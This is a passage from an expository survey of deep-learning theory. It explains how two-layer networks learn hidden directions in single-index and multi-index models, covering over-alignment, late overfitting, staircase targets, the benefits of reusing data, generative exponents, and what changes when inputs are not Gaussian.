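Yeom and colleagues repeated the comparison on synthetic pictures of ten dog breeds, using an image generator that let them control how varied the pictures were. The benefit of choosing the best c grew as the pictures became more varied. For ResNet-18, stopping training here at the lowest validation loss gave the same best c. All the experiments used stochastic gradient descent without momentum, weight decay or data augmentation, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary practice.

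To explain the peak, they analyse a simpler problem with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each input x is κys plus Gaussian noise, where s is a unit vector and κ is the signal strength. The best classifier uses the sign of x·s, so s takes the place of the hidden direction β*. The learner is a two-layer ReLU network whose initial weights have scale α, and a small α corresponds to strong feature learning.

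Training has two phases. In the first, the neurons that respond to the positive class rotate towards the mean of the positive training inputs, while the loss hardly changes. In the second, the loss falls but the neurons' direction changes little. A smaller α makes the first phase longer, and the angle between the neurons and the class mean at the end of that phase shrinks roughly in proportion to √α. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) derives a similar early phase, in which directions align while the training loss stays at its initial value.

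The learned classifier therefore ends up inside a cone around the class mean, and the cone is narrower when α is smaller. Yeom and colleagues split the classifier's error, beyond the unavoidable minimum, into two terms:

- **Over-alignment** is the excess error of the best classifier inside the cone. It is zero if the cone contains s and grows as the cone narrows around the class mean.
- **Over-fitting** is the difference between the learned classifier's error and that of the best one inside the cone. Their upper bound on this term grows as the cone widens.

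The weights over-align with the mean of the training sample, which differs from s because the noise in a finite sample does not average out completely. If there are n₊ positive examples and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, the angle φ between the class mean and s satisfies

tan²φ ≈ d/(κ²n₊).

Yeom and colleagues simulated a case with 128 dimensions, κ = 1.5 and 50 training examples, about 25 of them positive. The formula gives an angle of about 56 degrees between the class mean and s. A classifier pointing along the class mean would misclassify about 20% of new inputs, compared with 6.7% for one pointing along s. With 2,500 positive examples, the angle would be about 9 degrees and the error 6.9%.

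In this model, a larger overlap with s always lowers the error of a linear classifier, so over-alignment doesn't contradict even the strong form of the claim. The danger is in using a direction estimated from the training sample in place of the true one. Xᵀy/n has the same weakness because it also contains sampling noise. Yeom and colleagues prove that φ tends to zero when data are abundant, and the trade-off then disappears. Unequal input variances are a separate problem, because they can move the weights away from β* even with unlimited data.

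The theory does not fully explain the CIFAR results. A wider cone may contain a better classifier, but nothing guarantees that training will find it, and the theorem gives only an upper bound on the total error. The theorem also assumes that any two training inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they belong to opposite classes. The simulation with 50 examples did show the predicted U-shaped error.

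Experiments on deeper networks provide some indirect support. The theory predicts that the best c is at most of order 1/(n² × width), and the best values in five-layer convolutional networks followed this scaling closely. But the CIFAR experiments compare accuracies, not angles, so they do not show that over-alignment caused the drop in accuracy at small c.

### Learning the direction first and the noise later

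A network whose weights have aligned with β* can also lose that alignment if it trains too long on one sample. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies a network with N neurons as it fits noisy labels from a single-index model whose link has a linear part. The network is trained on the full sample throughout, using gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The sample size grows in proportion to Nd, and the second-layer weights start at a constant size.

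The network learns the hidden direction in a time that does not grow with N. Training and test error fall together, and if the link suits the activation, test error reaches the lowest value that the label noise allows. Training error then declines slowly for a long period while test error stays roughly constant. At times of order N, training error falls to zero because the network fits the noise in each label, while test error rises to the level of a kernel method with fixed features. The neurons' overlap with the hidden direction drops to order 1/√N.

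Fitting noise requires large second-layer weights. A theorem by Peter Bartlett limits how well a two-layer network can match random labels when the average size of these weights, a, is small. In this setting, it implies that a must reach order √N before the network can fit the noise exactly. The linear piece of the output, proportional to am, then has the right size only if m is of order 1/√N. This makes the quadratic piece, proportional to am², also of order 1/√N, so it vanishes in a large network. The algebra is the same as in Imai and colleagues' example, except that a grows here because of label noise rather than a mismatched activation.

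In one of Montanari and Urbani's examples, the activation equals the link function, the nonlinear part makes up 16% of the noiseless label variance, and the noise has variance 0.09. At the end of the first stage, the expected squared error on new noisy labels is 0.09, the minimum. After overfitting, it is roughly 0.26 to 0.30, according to their formula for networks with large second-layer weights. This is no better than the best linear predictor, which has an error of 0.26, so the network loses all the benefit of having learned the nonlinear part.

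Montanari and Urbani prove that the early dynamics follow the simple equations for an infinitely wide network. For bounded activations, they also prove that the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below N^(1/4). The evidence for their account of overfitting at times of order N is weaker. It comes from a calculation that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions, although simulations of actual networks in 200 dimensions agree well with the calculation.

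The obvious remedy is to stop training early, ideally at the end of the first stage. Larger networks leave more time to do this, because overfitting starts later as N grows if the ratio of samples to parameters stays fixed.

Late overfitting is consistent with the strong form of the claim, because the test error rises as the overlap falls. But it shows that alignment can be lost during training. A network whose overlap is close to 1 early in training can later predict no better than a linear fit, so the overlap and the test error have to be measured at the same point in training.

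## What does an analysis of a single step leave out?

The proofs about a single gradient step cover a procedure that differs from ordinary training in three ways. The second layer stays frozen while the first layer is updated, the step is unusually large, and the second layer is then refit on new data. These choices make the mathematics tractable, but each leaves out something that affects how well the weights align.

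Freezing the second layer at small random values keeps the network's output close to zero, so the first gradient depends on the labels alone and the neurons do not influence one another. This excludes any feedback between the layers. Such feedback can do harm, as in Imai and colleagues' example of a network that loses its direction, or help, as in Tsiolis and colleagues' single-pass method for z³ − 3z.

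A step of order √N does in one update what ordinary training does over many. Analysing only that step therefore leaves out the slow growth of the overlap, in which each gain makes the next one easier. It also overstates how many samples learning needs. For an information exponent of 3 in 10,000 dimensions, one large step needs on the order of a trillion samples, while online gradient descent needs about a hundred million.

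The proofs assume that the second layer is refit on fresh data, which makes the trained first-layer weights independent of that data. In practice, both layers usually train on the same examples many times. The proofs therefore don't cover the overfitting that reuse can cause, or a benefit of reuse that is very large for some targets.

### What one step can find

In the proportional regime, the first update has rank close to one and its direction comes only from the linear part of the target. Suppose the label is

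y = z₁ + 2z₂ + (z₃² − 1),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the projections of the input onto three perpendicular hidden directions e₁, e₂ and e₃. The first step turns the weights towards e₁ + 2e₂. It cannot separate e₁ from e₂, and it does not find e₃ at all.

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, worked out how much data a single step needs to find the target's directions. When the target has a linear part, about d samples are necessary and sufficient to find one direction. With about d² samples, one step can find several directions, but only those in the quadratic part. This also requires that the target has no linear part or that the learner subtracts it first, as Damian and colleagues do. Directions that first appear in the degree-k part need about d^k samples.

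They illustrated this with 40 neurons in d = 512 dimensions, using d² = 262,144 samples and targets of the form h(z₁) + h(z₂). For h(z) = z, every neuron's gradient lay along e₁ + e₂. For h(z) = z² − 1, the gradients spread out over the plane of e₁ and e₂, so different neurons learned different directions.

Finding one direction can still lower the error on parts of the target that combine it with other directions. Dandi and colleagues compared the targets z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃ in 256 dimensions, with 4 to 16 samples per dimension. One step finds only e₁ in both cases. After the refit, wide networks predicted the first target much better than random features did, but showed no such gain on the second.

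The difference comes from what remains once z₁ is known. For a given z₁, z₁z₂ is linear in z₂, and a wide layer of random neurons can fit linear functions. However, z₂z₃ is still quadratic. A wide network can therefore use a direction that its weights don't overlap with, if the target is linear in that direction once the learned directions are fixed.

### The staircase property

More steps can find more directions without increasing the batch beyond order d. After the first step on z₁ + z₁z₂, the weights contain some of e₁, so the slope σ′(w·x) of each neuron's activation depends on z₁. Write s(z₁) for its average at a given z₁. The component of the next gradient along e₂ is then the average of

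z₁z₂ · s(z₁) · z₂,

which equals the average of z₁s(z₁) and is generally not zero. The second step finds e₂ because the first one found e₁.

In general, fixing the coordinates already found leaves a function of the remaining ones. The next step finds every direction that appears in the linear part of that function for some value of the fixed coordinates. A target has the staircase property if repeating this process finds all its hidden directions. Abbe and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 for Boolean inputs, and Dandi and colleagues proved a version for Gaussian inputs and large steps, with a fresh batch at each step. Their theorem covers a fixed number of neurons and steps, and polynomial activations whose degree is at least that of the target.

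One of their examples has three directions:

y = z₁ + z₁z₂ + (z₂³ − 3z₂)z₃.

The only linear part is z₁, so the first step finds e₁. With z₁ fixed, z₁z₂ is linear in z₂, so the second step finds e₂. The last term contributes nothing yet, because z₂³ − 3z₂ averages to zero. Once z₂ is fixed too, that term is linear in z₃, so the third step finds e₃.

The three terms have variances 1, 1 and 6, which gives the lowest test error possible after each step:

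| Steps taken | Directions found | Lowest error, fixed width | Lowest error, width proportional to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | e₁ | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | e₁, e₂ | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | e₁, e₂, e₃ | 0 | 0 |

At fixed width, a network that has found two of the three directions still has an error of at least 75% of the label variance. With width proportional to d, those two directions are enough because the refit can fit the part that is linear in z₃. Dandi and colleagues prove that the fixed-width values are lower bounds and conjecture that networks with enough neurons come close to them. For wide networks, they prove the bound after one step, while the value after two steps follows from a conjecture.

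The target z₁ + z₂z₃ lacks the staircase property. With z₁ fixed, z₂z₃ has no linear part, so the network can't learn e₂ or e₃ in any fixed number of steps with fresh batches of order d. Changing one sign in a target can also determine whether the network learns a second direction. For both z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂² and z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂², the network learns e₁ + e₂ in the first step. The difference of squares equals (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂), which is linear in z₁ − z₂ once z₁ + z₂ is fixed, so the network learns e₁ − e₂ in the second step. The sum of squares has no such linear term, so the network never separates e₁ from e₂.

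### The second step in a wide network

The staircase theorem assumes a fixed number of neurons as d grows. Moniri and Hassani analyse a second step in the proportional regime, where the width grows with d. They keep the second layer frozen and use step sizes η₁ of order N^α₁ and η₂ of order N^α₂, with both exponents at least 0 and below 1/2.

The first step moves every neuron along u = Xᵀy/n. A neuron's input on example j therefore shifts by an amount proportional to η₁a_i ŷ_j, where ŷ_j = x_j·u is the prediction of a simple linear estimator. This shift changes the slope of the activation, and the second gradient contains that slope. Expanding it in powers of the shift shows that, apart from constants, the second step adds

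η₂a_i · [v₀ + (η₁a_i)v₁ + (η₁a_i)²v₂ + …]

to neuron i, where

v_k = (1/n) Σ_j y_j ŷ_j^k x_j.

The vector v₀ is the same label-weighted average as before, and the other vectors are new. The constant in front of v_k is proportional to the activation's Hermite coefficient of degree k + 1.

Each a_i is about 1/√N, so every extra power of η₁a_i shrinks a term by a factor of N^(1/2 − α₁). Across the whole network, the term containing v_k has size N^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)). It remains visible beside the random initial weights when this exponent is at least 0, so the number of new directions is

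⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The number also cannot exceed the degree of the activation minus one. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.4, the formula gives four new directions. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.2 it gives none.

When α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, the second step adds no new kind of direction. If it reuses the first batch, the two steps have the same effect as one step of size η₁ + η₂. This always happens when η₁ has constant order, whatever the second step size. A one-step analysis therefore leaves out little for small steps in this regime, and much more for large ones.

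The formula counts directions in the weights, but whether those directions align with the target depends on the data. Moniri and Hassani consider a target that is a sum of link functions, one for each hidden direction. They prove that if the second step uses a fresh batch, no v_k aligns with a hidden direction whose link function has no linear part. A second step on a fresh batch can, however, separate directions that the first step merged if their link functions have linear parts. For the target z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂², for example, their formula gives a v₁ whose target component lies along e₁ − e₂, which agrees with the staircase rule.

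### What changes when the second step reuses the data

With the same batch in both steps, the second can find a direction even if the target has no linear part. The reason is that the linear estimator has partly memorised its training labels. Its prediction for training example j is

ŷ_j = (1/n) Σ_l y_l (x_l·x_j).

The term with l = j equals y_j|x_j|²/n, and |x_j|² is close to d, so this term is about (d/n)y_j. If the target has no linear part, the remaining terms amount to Gaussian noise, so ŷ_j is a fraction of the true label plus noise on a reused example and only noise on a fresh one.

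For the target y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero. With reused data, v₂ is the average of yŷ²x, which contains the term (d/n)²y³x. The average of y³z is 324, so the component of v₂ along β* tends to 324(d/n)². With fresh data, ŷ is independent of the label, so the average of yŷ²z equals the average of yz times the average of ŷ². This product is zero because the average of yz is zero.

In the earlier simulation of this target, the first step produced only a spike of noise. Moniri and Hassani then took a second step, using tanh neurons and step sizes of N^0.3 and N^0.4, or about 20 and 53. The formula allows two new directions, v₁ and v₂, but tanh is odd, so its degree-2 Hermite coefficient is zero and only v₂ remains. When the second step reused the same data, the weight matrix had two spikes. The top singular vector was still u, and the second aligned with β*. With fresh data, neither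 singular vector aligned with β*.

Examining only the top singular vector would have revealed no alignment in either case. In a further simulation with 6,000 samples and between 600 and 12,000 dimensions, the component of v₂ along β*, averaged over 100 trials, closely followed the theoretical formula. This component shrinks as the number of samples per dimension grows, because the estimator then memorises less of each label. These theorems concern only the weights, and Moniri and Hassani do not calculate the test error after the second step.

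### Transforming the labels

Memorisation helps because it replaces the label y by a power of y, and a power can have a linear part when y has none. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, show the same mechanism in a single neuron that starts at zero and takes two steps on one example. Leaving out the part of the gradient that does not involve the label, the weights become

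ησ′(0)yx + ηyσ′(ησ′(0)|x|²y)x.

The first step makes the neuron's response to x depend on y, so in the second step the slope σ′ is a nonlinear function of y. If η|x|² has constant order, expanding σ′ gives y², y³ and higher powers with weights that do not vanish as d grows. The neuron therefore trains as if on transformed labels, although the loss function stays the same.

Damian and colleagues introduced the matching measure of difficulty, the generative exponent, in 2024. A link function's generative exponent is the smallest information exponent obtainable by first applying some function to the labels. It never exceeds the information exponent and can be much smaller.

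| Link function | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Transformation that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | y³ |
| z² | 2 | 2 | none needed |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | y² |
| z²exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | none needed |

Any function of an even function is even, so an even link cannot have a generative exponent of 1. For polynomial links the exponent is at most 2, and it equals 2 exactly when the polynomial is even. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the last row of the table as an example of a harder link in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* For this link, each label below the maximum corresponds to two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Their probabilities are inversely proportional to their distances from 1, so z² − 1 averages to zero at every label, and no transformation of the label can produce a quadratic part.

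### How many samples reuse saves

Lee and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial link function, a two-layer network can reach a small test error from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors. Online gradient descent needs d^(k−1) samples when the information exponent k is at least 3. Lee and colleagues' result disproved a 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that about d^(k/2) samples are optimal for SGD on the squared or correlation loss. The conjectured number matches a lower bound by Damian and colleagues, but that bound does not cover gradient descent on reused data.

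The algorithm draws a fresh batch for every two steps and uses it in both. After each pair of steps, the weights move only a small part of the way to their new value, which limits the overlap lost when they are rescaled to length 1. The neurons have polynomial activations with random coefficients, so that the signs of some neurons' Hermite coefficients match those of the link function. Without that match, a neuron could stop at a partial overlap, as in Ben Arous and colleagues' example with mismatched quartic terms. Weak recovery alone does not guarantee a small test error, so Lee and colleagues also prove that the overlap of the matching neurons keeps rising towards 1. The algorithm fits the second layer only after this rise. The number of samples also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial.

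Another experiment used a more ordinary procedure to train 1,024 ReLU neurons on z³ − 3z. Gradient descent on one fixed batch for 16,384 steps reached a low test error with a sample size roughly proportional to d. Online descent, with eight new examples per step, did not achieve weak recovery even with on the order of d² samples.

When the generative exponent s is at least 3, Lee and colleagues' method needs about d^(s−1) samples. Chen and colleagues reduce this to d^(s/2), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound for algorithms that receive averages of any function of input and label. Their method perturbs the weights at random, averages the resulting gradients, and uses an activation chosen with knowledge of s. For the link function z²exp(−z²), which has s = 4, this reduces the number of samples needed in 10,000 dimensions from a trillion to a hundred million, ignoring constants.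 In simulations with this link, the number of samples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted, but the simulations covered only a narrow range of dimensions, from 37 to 122.

### The learning rate decides which exponent governs

Reusing examples does not help if the steps are too small. Tsiolis and colleagues study a neuron that takes two steps on each example, the first with learning rate η. The power y^k enters the second step with a weight of about (ηd)^(k−1), where η is at most of order 1/d. When η is much smaller than 1/d, the higher powers of y are too weak to matter.

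For z³ − 3z, the label y has information exponent 3 and its square y² has information exponent 2. Learning from y takes about d² samples, and learning from y² takes about d/(ηd)². The neuron needs the smaller number of samples, provided the activation has suitable coefficients. The two numbers are equal when η = d^(−3/2), which is one millionth when d = 10,000.

| First learning rate η | Samples needed at d = 10,000 |
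|---|---|
| 0.000001 or less | 100 million |
| 0.00001 | 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The counts leave out constants and logarithms. In this example the cube, which has information exponent 1, gives no further improvement, because d log d and d differ only by a logarithmic factor.

The same trade-off appears in their single-pass method that also trains the second layer. There, y² enters the first-layer update with a weight equal to the second layer's learning rate. For z³ − 3z, the method still needs d² samples if that rate is below about d^(−1/2), but only about d samples if the rate is of constant order. A simulation with one neuron in 50 dimensions showed both regimes.

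This dependence may explain why the best general guarantees for gradient flow on the full sample still depend on the information exponent. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that this is puzzling, because gradient flow reuses every example at every moment. But its steps are infinitely small, so two consecutive steps transform the labels by a negligible amount. The guarantees are upper bounds, however, so gradient flow may need fewer samples.

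### Training for longer on the same data

A two-step analysis doesn't capture everything that reuse achieves. For an even link such as z², every transformation leaves an information exponent of at least 2, so the two-step mechanism still needs about d log d samples. Kovačević and colleagues show that full-batch training can remove the log d factor. With a truncated quadratic, which stops very large projections from producing very large labels, gradient flow on the correlation loss achieves weak recovery from about d samples. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from a small initialisation, achieves strong recovery with about d samples and about log d steps.

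The first of these results depends on truncation. With the untruncated link z² and the correlation loss, full-batch flow fails whenever n is much smaller than d log d. The flow converges to the top eigenvector of a sum of matrices y_jx_jx_jᵀ, and the few examples with exceptionally large labels can outweigh the signal from all the others.

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) examines what happens after the early steps. It calls a set of hidden directions hard if the input's projection onto the set averages to zero given the label and the projections onto all the other hidden directions. The single direction of an even link is hard. So are e₂ and e₃ in z₁ + z₂z₃, because reversing the signs of both z₂ and z₃ leaves the label unchanged. With n proportional to d, the weights' overlap with hard directions tends to zero after any fixed number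 of full-batch steps, even though every step reuses the same data.

Learning can begin later, when the gradient is small and the curvature of the training loss determines where descent goes. If the number of samples per dimension exceeds a threshold, the loss curves downwards along a direction that overlaps with the hidden one, and descent can follow it. For a single neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the link z², the predicted threshold is about 6 samples per dimension. The training used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of any one example. Simulations in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions agreed well with the prediction. The best spectral methods need only half a sample per dimension for weak recovery.

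In one run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 samples per dimension, the training loss fell at first while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the overlap remained low. The overlap then rose to almost 1, and the gap between training and test loss closed. This delayed improvement resembles grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it begins to fit its training data. Montanari and Wang prove where the downward curvature appears, but they do not prove that gradient descent then follows it to the hidden direction, which would take on the order of log d steps. Their account also predicts a longer delay as the sample size approaches the threshold from above, because the downward curvature weakens.

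## Which parts of the argument need Gaussian inputs or Gaussian noise?

Nearly all the theorems so far assume inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates. Real inputs rarely satisfy this, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values and most words are absent from most documents. The argument uses Gaussian inputs in four steps, each of which requires a different property of them.

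| Step | Why it works for Gaussian inputs | What is enough instead |
|---|---|---|
| The average of yx points along β* (Stein's identity) | The part of x perpendicular to β* is independent of x·β* | The perpendicular part averages to zero at every value of x·β* |
| The loss depends on the overlap m alone (Hermite orthogonality) | The joint distribution of x·w and x·β* depends only on m | Rotational symmetry, with other polynomials in place of the powers of m |
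| The inputs alone reveal nothing about β* | The inputs look the same in every direction | Rotational symmetry |
| Exact test-error curves (Gaussian equivalence) | Random neurons act like noisy linear features | For some mixtures, a version that holds within each part |

A distribution is rotationally symmetric if rotating all the inputs leaves it unchanged. The uniform distribution on a sphere is rotationally symmetric, but its coordinates are not independent. Only the Gaussian has both properties, so any other distribution lacks at least one. Losing independence weakens the argument much less than losing rotational symmetry.

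The near rank-one form of the first gradient depends less on the data being Gaussian. It relies on each neuron's input w_i·x being close to Gaussian, which holds for many kinds of data because, with random weights, w_i·x is a sum of many small terms. Ba and colleagues expect that a weaker condition, under which the data points are nearly perpendicular to one another, could replace their Gaussian assumption, but they don't prove it.

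### Label noise

The distribution of the label noise matters much less. Noise that averages to zero at every input leaves the average of yx unchanged. With a finite sample, the noise makes Xᵀy/n less accurate, but only its variance enters the formula for the angle.

In the ReLU example with four samples per dimension, suppose we shift each label up or down by 0.5, tossing a fair coin for each one. The average squared label rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the cosine between Xᵀy/n and β* falls from 0.82 to 0.76. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes both by the same amount.

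The main theorems don't require Gaussian noise. Ba and colleagues assume only sub-Gaussian noise, such as coin-toss noise, whose extreme values are at most about as common as a Gaussian's. Ben Arous and colleagues need even less for online gradient descent: the noise must have mean zero and slightly more than four finite moments. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom qualifies, although it produces far more extreme values than a Gaussian. Some limit on extreme values is necessary because each online step uses a single example, so one enormous label could move the weight vector far in the wrong direction.

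For a linear link, the inputs need not be Gaussian either. If the coordinates of x are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of (x·β*)x is β* whatever their distribution. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that online descent then behaves as it does for any target with information exponent 1, if the input coordinates have ten finite moments and the noise has five.

Some lower bounds require noisy labels. When the labels are noiseless, certain specialised algorithms can recover β* from fewer samples than these bounds allow, but they are not robust to noise. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* excludes these algorithms by assuming that the labels contain enough randomness, which does not have to be Gaussian.

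### A counterexample with random signs

Now suppose each input coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The mean is still 0, the variance is still 1 and the coordinates are still uncorrelated. Let β* have weight 0.8 on the first coordinate, 0.6 on the second and 0 on the rest, and let the label be y = (x·β*)³. The label then depends only on the signs of the first two coordinates, which have four equally likely combinations.

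| x₁ | x₂ | x·β* | y | y·x₁ | y·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.744 | 2.744 | 2.744 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.008 | −0.008 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.008 | 0.008 | −0.008 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 | −2.744 | 2.744 | 2.744 |
| Average | | | | 1.376 | 1.368 |

The average of yx is therefore (1.376, 1.368, 0, …), which gives the two coordinates almost equal weight. Its overlap with β* is 0.990, an angle of 8 degrees. With Gaussian inputs the average would be 3β*, or (2.4, 1.8, 0, …). More data would not remove the 8-degree angle, because the average is already taken over the whole distribution.

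Stein's identity fails here because uncorrelated projections are no longer independent. The direction (0.6, −0.8) is perpendicular to β*, and the input's projection onto it is uncorrelated with x·β*. But that projection is −0.2 whenever x·β* is 1.4, and 1.4 whenever x·β* is 0.2. Nearly all the weight from the cubic label falls on cases where x·β* is ±1.4, so the perpendicular part does not cancel and contributes −0.27, compared with 1.92 along β*.

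The error affects the direction of the first step, and later steps could correct it. Without label noise, a neuron whose activation equals the link function has zero loss at β* for any input distribution.

Stein's conclusion holds for a ReLU target with any symmetric, uncorrelated inputs of unit variance. ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|. If x and −x are equally likely, the |z| part averages to zero when multiplied by x, and the z part gives β*/2. An experiment with only a ReLU target could therefore wrongly suggest that Gaussian inputs don't matter.

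The result changes more for the link z³ − 3z. With Gaussian inputs, the average of yx is zero. With random-sign inputs, it is (−1.02, −0.43, 0, …), which has an overlap of −0.97 with β*. The first step now gets a strong signal, but that signal points 14 degrees away from −β*. The information exponent of 3 comes from the Gaussian Hermite expansion, so it no longer describes how hard this target is to learn.

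### Directions spread over many coordinates

For independent, symmetric coordinates with variance 1, both results follow from one formula. Coordinate i of the average yx is

3β*_i + κ(β*_i)³ for z³, and κ(β*_i)³ for z³ − 3z.

Here κ is the excess kurtosis of a coordinate, its average fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −2 for a random sign. The correction is cubic in the entries of β*, so it becomes tiny if β* is spread over many coordinates. For example, β* could repeat the pattern (0.8, 0.6) fifty times, divided by √50 to keep its length at 1. The angle between the average yx and β* then shrinks from 8 degrees to 0.1 for z³, and the length of the average falls from 1.11 to 0.02 for z³ − 3z.

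Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, prove a general bound of this kind for independent coordinates and smooth link functions. The loss, and its slope towards β*, differ from their Gaussian values by at most a constant times

√(Σ w_i⁴) + √(Σ (β*_i)⁴).

Each square root is 1 for a vector with a single non-zero coordinate and 1/√d for a vector whose coordinates all have the same magnitude, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. The square root for the β* in the counterexample is 0.73.

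An error of order 1/√d matters at a random start because the signal there is also small. With an information exponent of 2, the push on the overlap under Gaussian inputs is also of order 1/√d, so training can still escape the low-overlap region if it starts with a somewhat larger overlap than usual. With an exponent of 3, the push is only of order 1/d, and the permitted error could be much larger than that.

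Bruna and colleagues tested both cases on inputs whose coordinates were independent and uniformly distributed, with variance 1. A link with information exponent 2 was learned reliably, as with Gaussian inputs. With the link h₃, online descent converged quickly on Gaussian inputs, but on uniform inputs its overlap often stayed near zero.

The leading terms of the loss suggest why. If both w and β* are spread out, the average push on the overlap for h₃ is about

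6m² + 3κ/d.

A uniform coordinate has κ = −1.2, so the push is 6m² − 3.6/d. This is negative when m is between −0.77/√d and 0.77/√d, as it is for about 56% of random starts. From there the neuron drifts to an overlap of about −0.77/√d, where the push is zero, and tends to stay. Coordinates with a positive κ, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian, would help the neuron to escape. The effect is no larger than the 1/d scale of the h₃ term, so a distribution can look almost Gaussian in most directions and still change whether descent succeeds.

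Even for exponent 2, the theory for independent coordinates is incomplete. The bound is useful only while the weight vector stays spread out, and the proof does not rule out that training reaches vectors concentrated on a few coordinates. Bruna and colleagues conjecture that online descent avoids such vectors. For a smaller class of inputs, whose distribution is within about 1/√d of Gaussian in every two-dimensional projection, they prove that online descent recovers β* for smooth links with an exponent of at most 2. However, the starting overlap must be about √(log d) times the usual size, so the number of random starts needed can grow as a power of d.

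### Inputs with rotational symmetry

If the inputs are rotationally symmetric, the average first step still lies exactly along β*, even if the inputs aren't Gaussian. Reversing the part of x perpendicular to β* changes neither the distribution of the inputs nor the label, so contributions from that part cancel on average. The average of yx is therefore a multiple of β*. The multiple is the average of y(x·β*), which can be zero, as it is for even links.

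The loss still depends only on m, but Bruna and colleagues show that its terms are now Gegenbauer polynomials in m instead of powers of m. These polynomials are orthogonal under the distribution of one coordinate of a random point on a sphere. They resemble powers when m is large but oscillate when m is of order 1/√d, which is where training starts.

For the link h₄ and Gaussian inputs, the push on a positive overlap is always positive and proportional to m³. On a sphere, the corresponding degree-4 link gives a push proportional to

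m³ − 3m/(d + 4).

This pushes the neuron back towards zero overlap when m is below √(3/(d + 4)). In 50 dimensions that threshold is 0.24. A typical random overlap is 0.14, and about one random start in ten has an overlap, positive or negative, larger than the threshold. In simulations by Bruna and colleagues with a degree-4 link, random starts seldom led to recovery, but starts at an overlap of 0.4 usually did.

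The threshold shrinks at the same rate as the overlap of a random start, so the chance of a good start does not vanish as d grows. From a good start, the number of samples needed depends on d as it does in the Gaussian case. Bruna and colleagues prove this under mild conditions on the link and on the distribution of input lengths. A learner may need several random starts to find the direction.

*Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* goes further and asks how many samples any efficient algorithm needs when the inputs are rotationally symmetric. It writes each input as a length r times a direction u and replaces Hermite polynomials with spherical harmonics, which are polynomials in u sorted by degree. There are about d^ℓ independent harmonics of degree ℓ. If S_ℓ is the strength of the signal that the label and length carry about the degree-ℓ part, learning from that degree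 alone requires about

d^(ℓ/2)/S_ℓ samples and d^ℓ/S_ℓ units of computing time

for ℓ ≥ 2, with a slightly different rule for ℓ = 1. The learner can choose whichever degree is cheapest.

The harmonic degree that needs the fewest samples may not be the one that needs the least time. In one constructed example, one method needs about d⁵ samples and d¹⁰ time, while another needs d⁶ samples and d⁸ time. No known algorithm achieves both d⁵ samples and d⁸ time, and the bounds suggest that none can. With Gaussian inputs, a method using harmonics of degree 1 or 2 is best for both samples and time, so this trade-off never arises. Without independence, the sample count can therefore still be calculated over degrees, but a single exponent may no longer summarise it.

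The same analysis shows that algorithms that ignore the length of a Gaussian input need much more computing time, even though the length carries no information about β*. For a target with generative exponent s, the number of samples stays at d^(s/2), but the computing time rises from about d^(s/2+1) to d^s. With s = 4 and d = 10,000, this is an increase from about a trillion steps to ten thousand trillion.

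The link z³ − 3z shows how length can help. Among inputs of a fixed length r, the average of y(x·β*) is

(3r²/d) · (r²/(d + 2) − 1).

The linear signal is positive for long inputs and negative for short ones, and it cancels exactly over the Gaussian distribution of lengths. A method can preserve the signal by giving long and short inputs weights of opposite sign. Ordinary online gradient descent hardly uses length, which helps to explain why it needs more computation than the best methods. Scaling every input to length 1, a common preparation step, removes the length information.

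### Mixtures and the error curves

Data with several classes often form clusters, which no single Gaussian describes well. A Gaussian mixture draws each input from one of several Gaussian distributions, called components. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) studies Gaussian mixture inputs in the proportional regime. In its main theorems, every component has mean zero and variance 1, except in a few directions where the variance is larger. The label depends on one hidden projection and may also depend on the component.

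The first gradient is still close to a rank-one matrix, and the neurons still move along Xᵀy/n, though that vector may not point at β*. Stein's identity holds within each component, but if a component varies more in some directions, its contribution tilts towards them, and these directions can differ between components. Demir and Doğan do not measure the overlap with β*.

Gaussian equivalence fails for the mixture as a whole, but it can be restored by treating each component separately. Once the component and the input's projections onto Xᵀy/n and the component's high-variance directions are fixed, the rest of the input acts like Gaussian noise. Gaussian features with the same conditional mean and covariance therefore give the same limiting training error. Under an additional technical assumption, they also give the same test error, which is the paper's main result.

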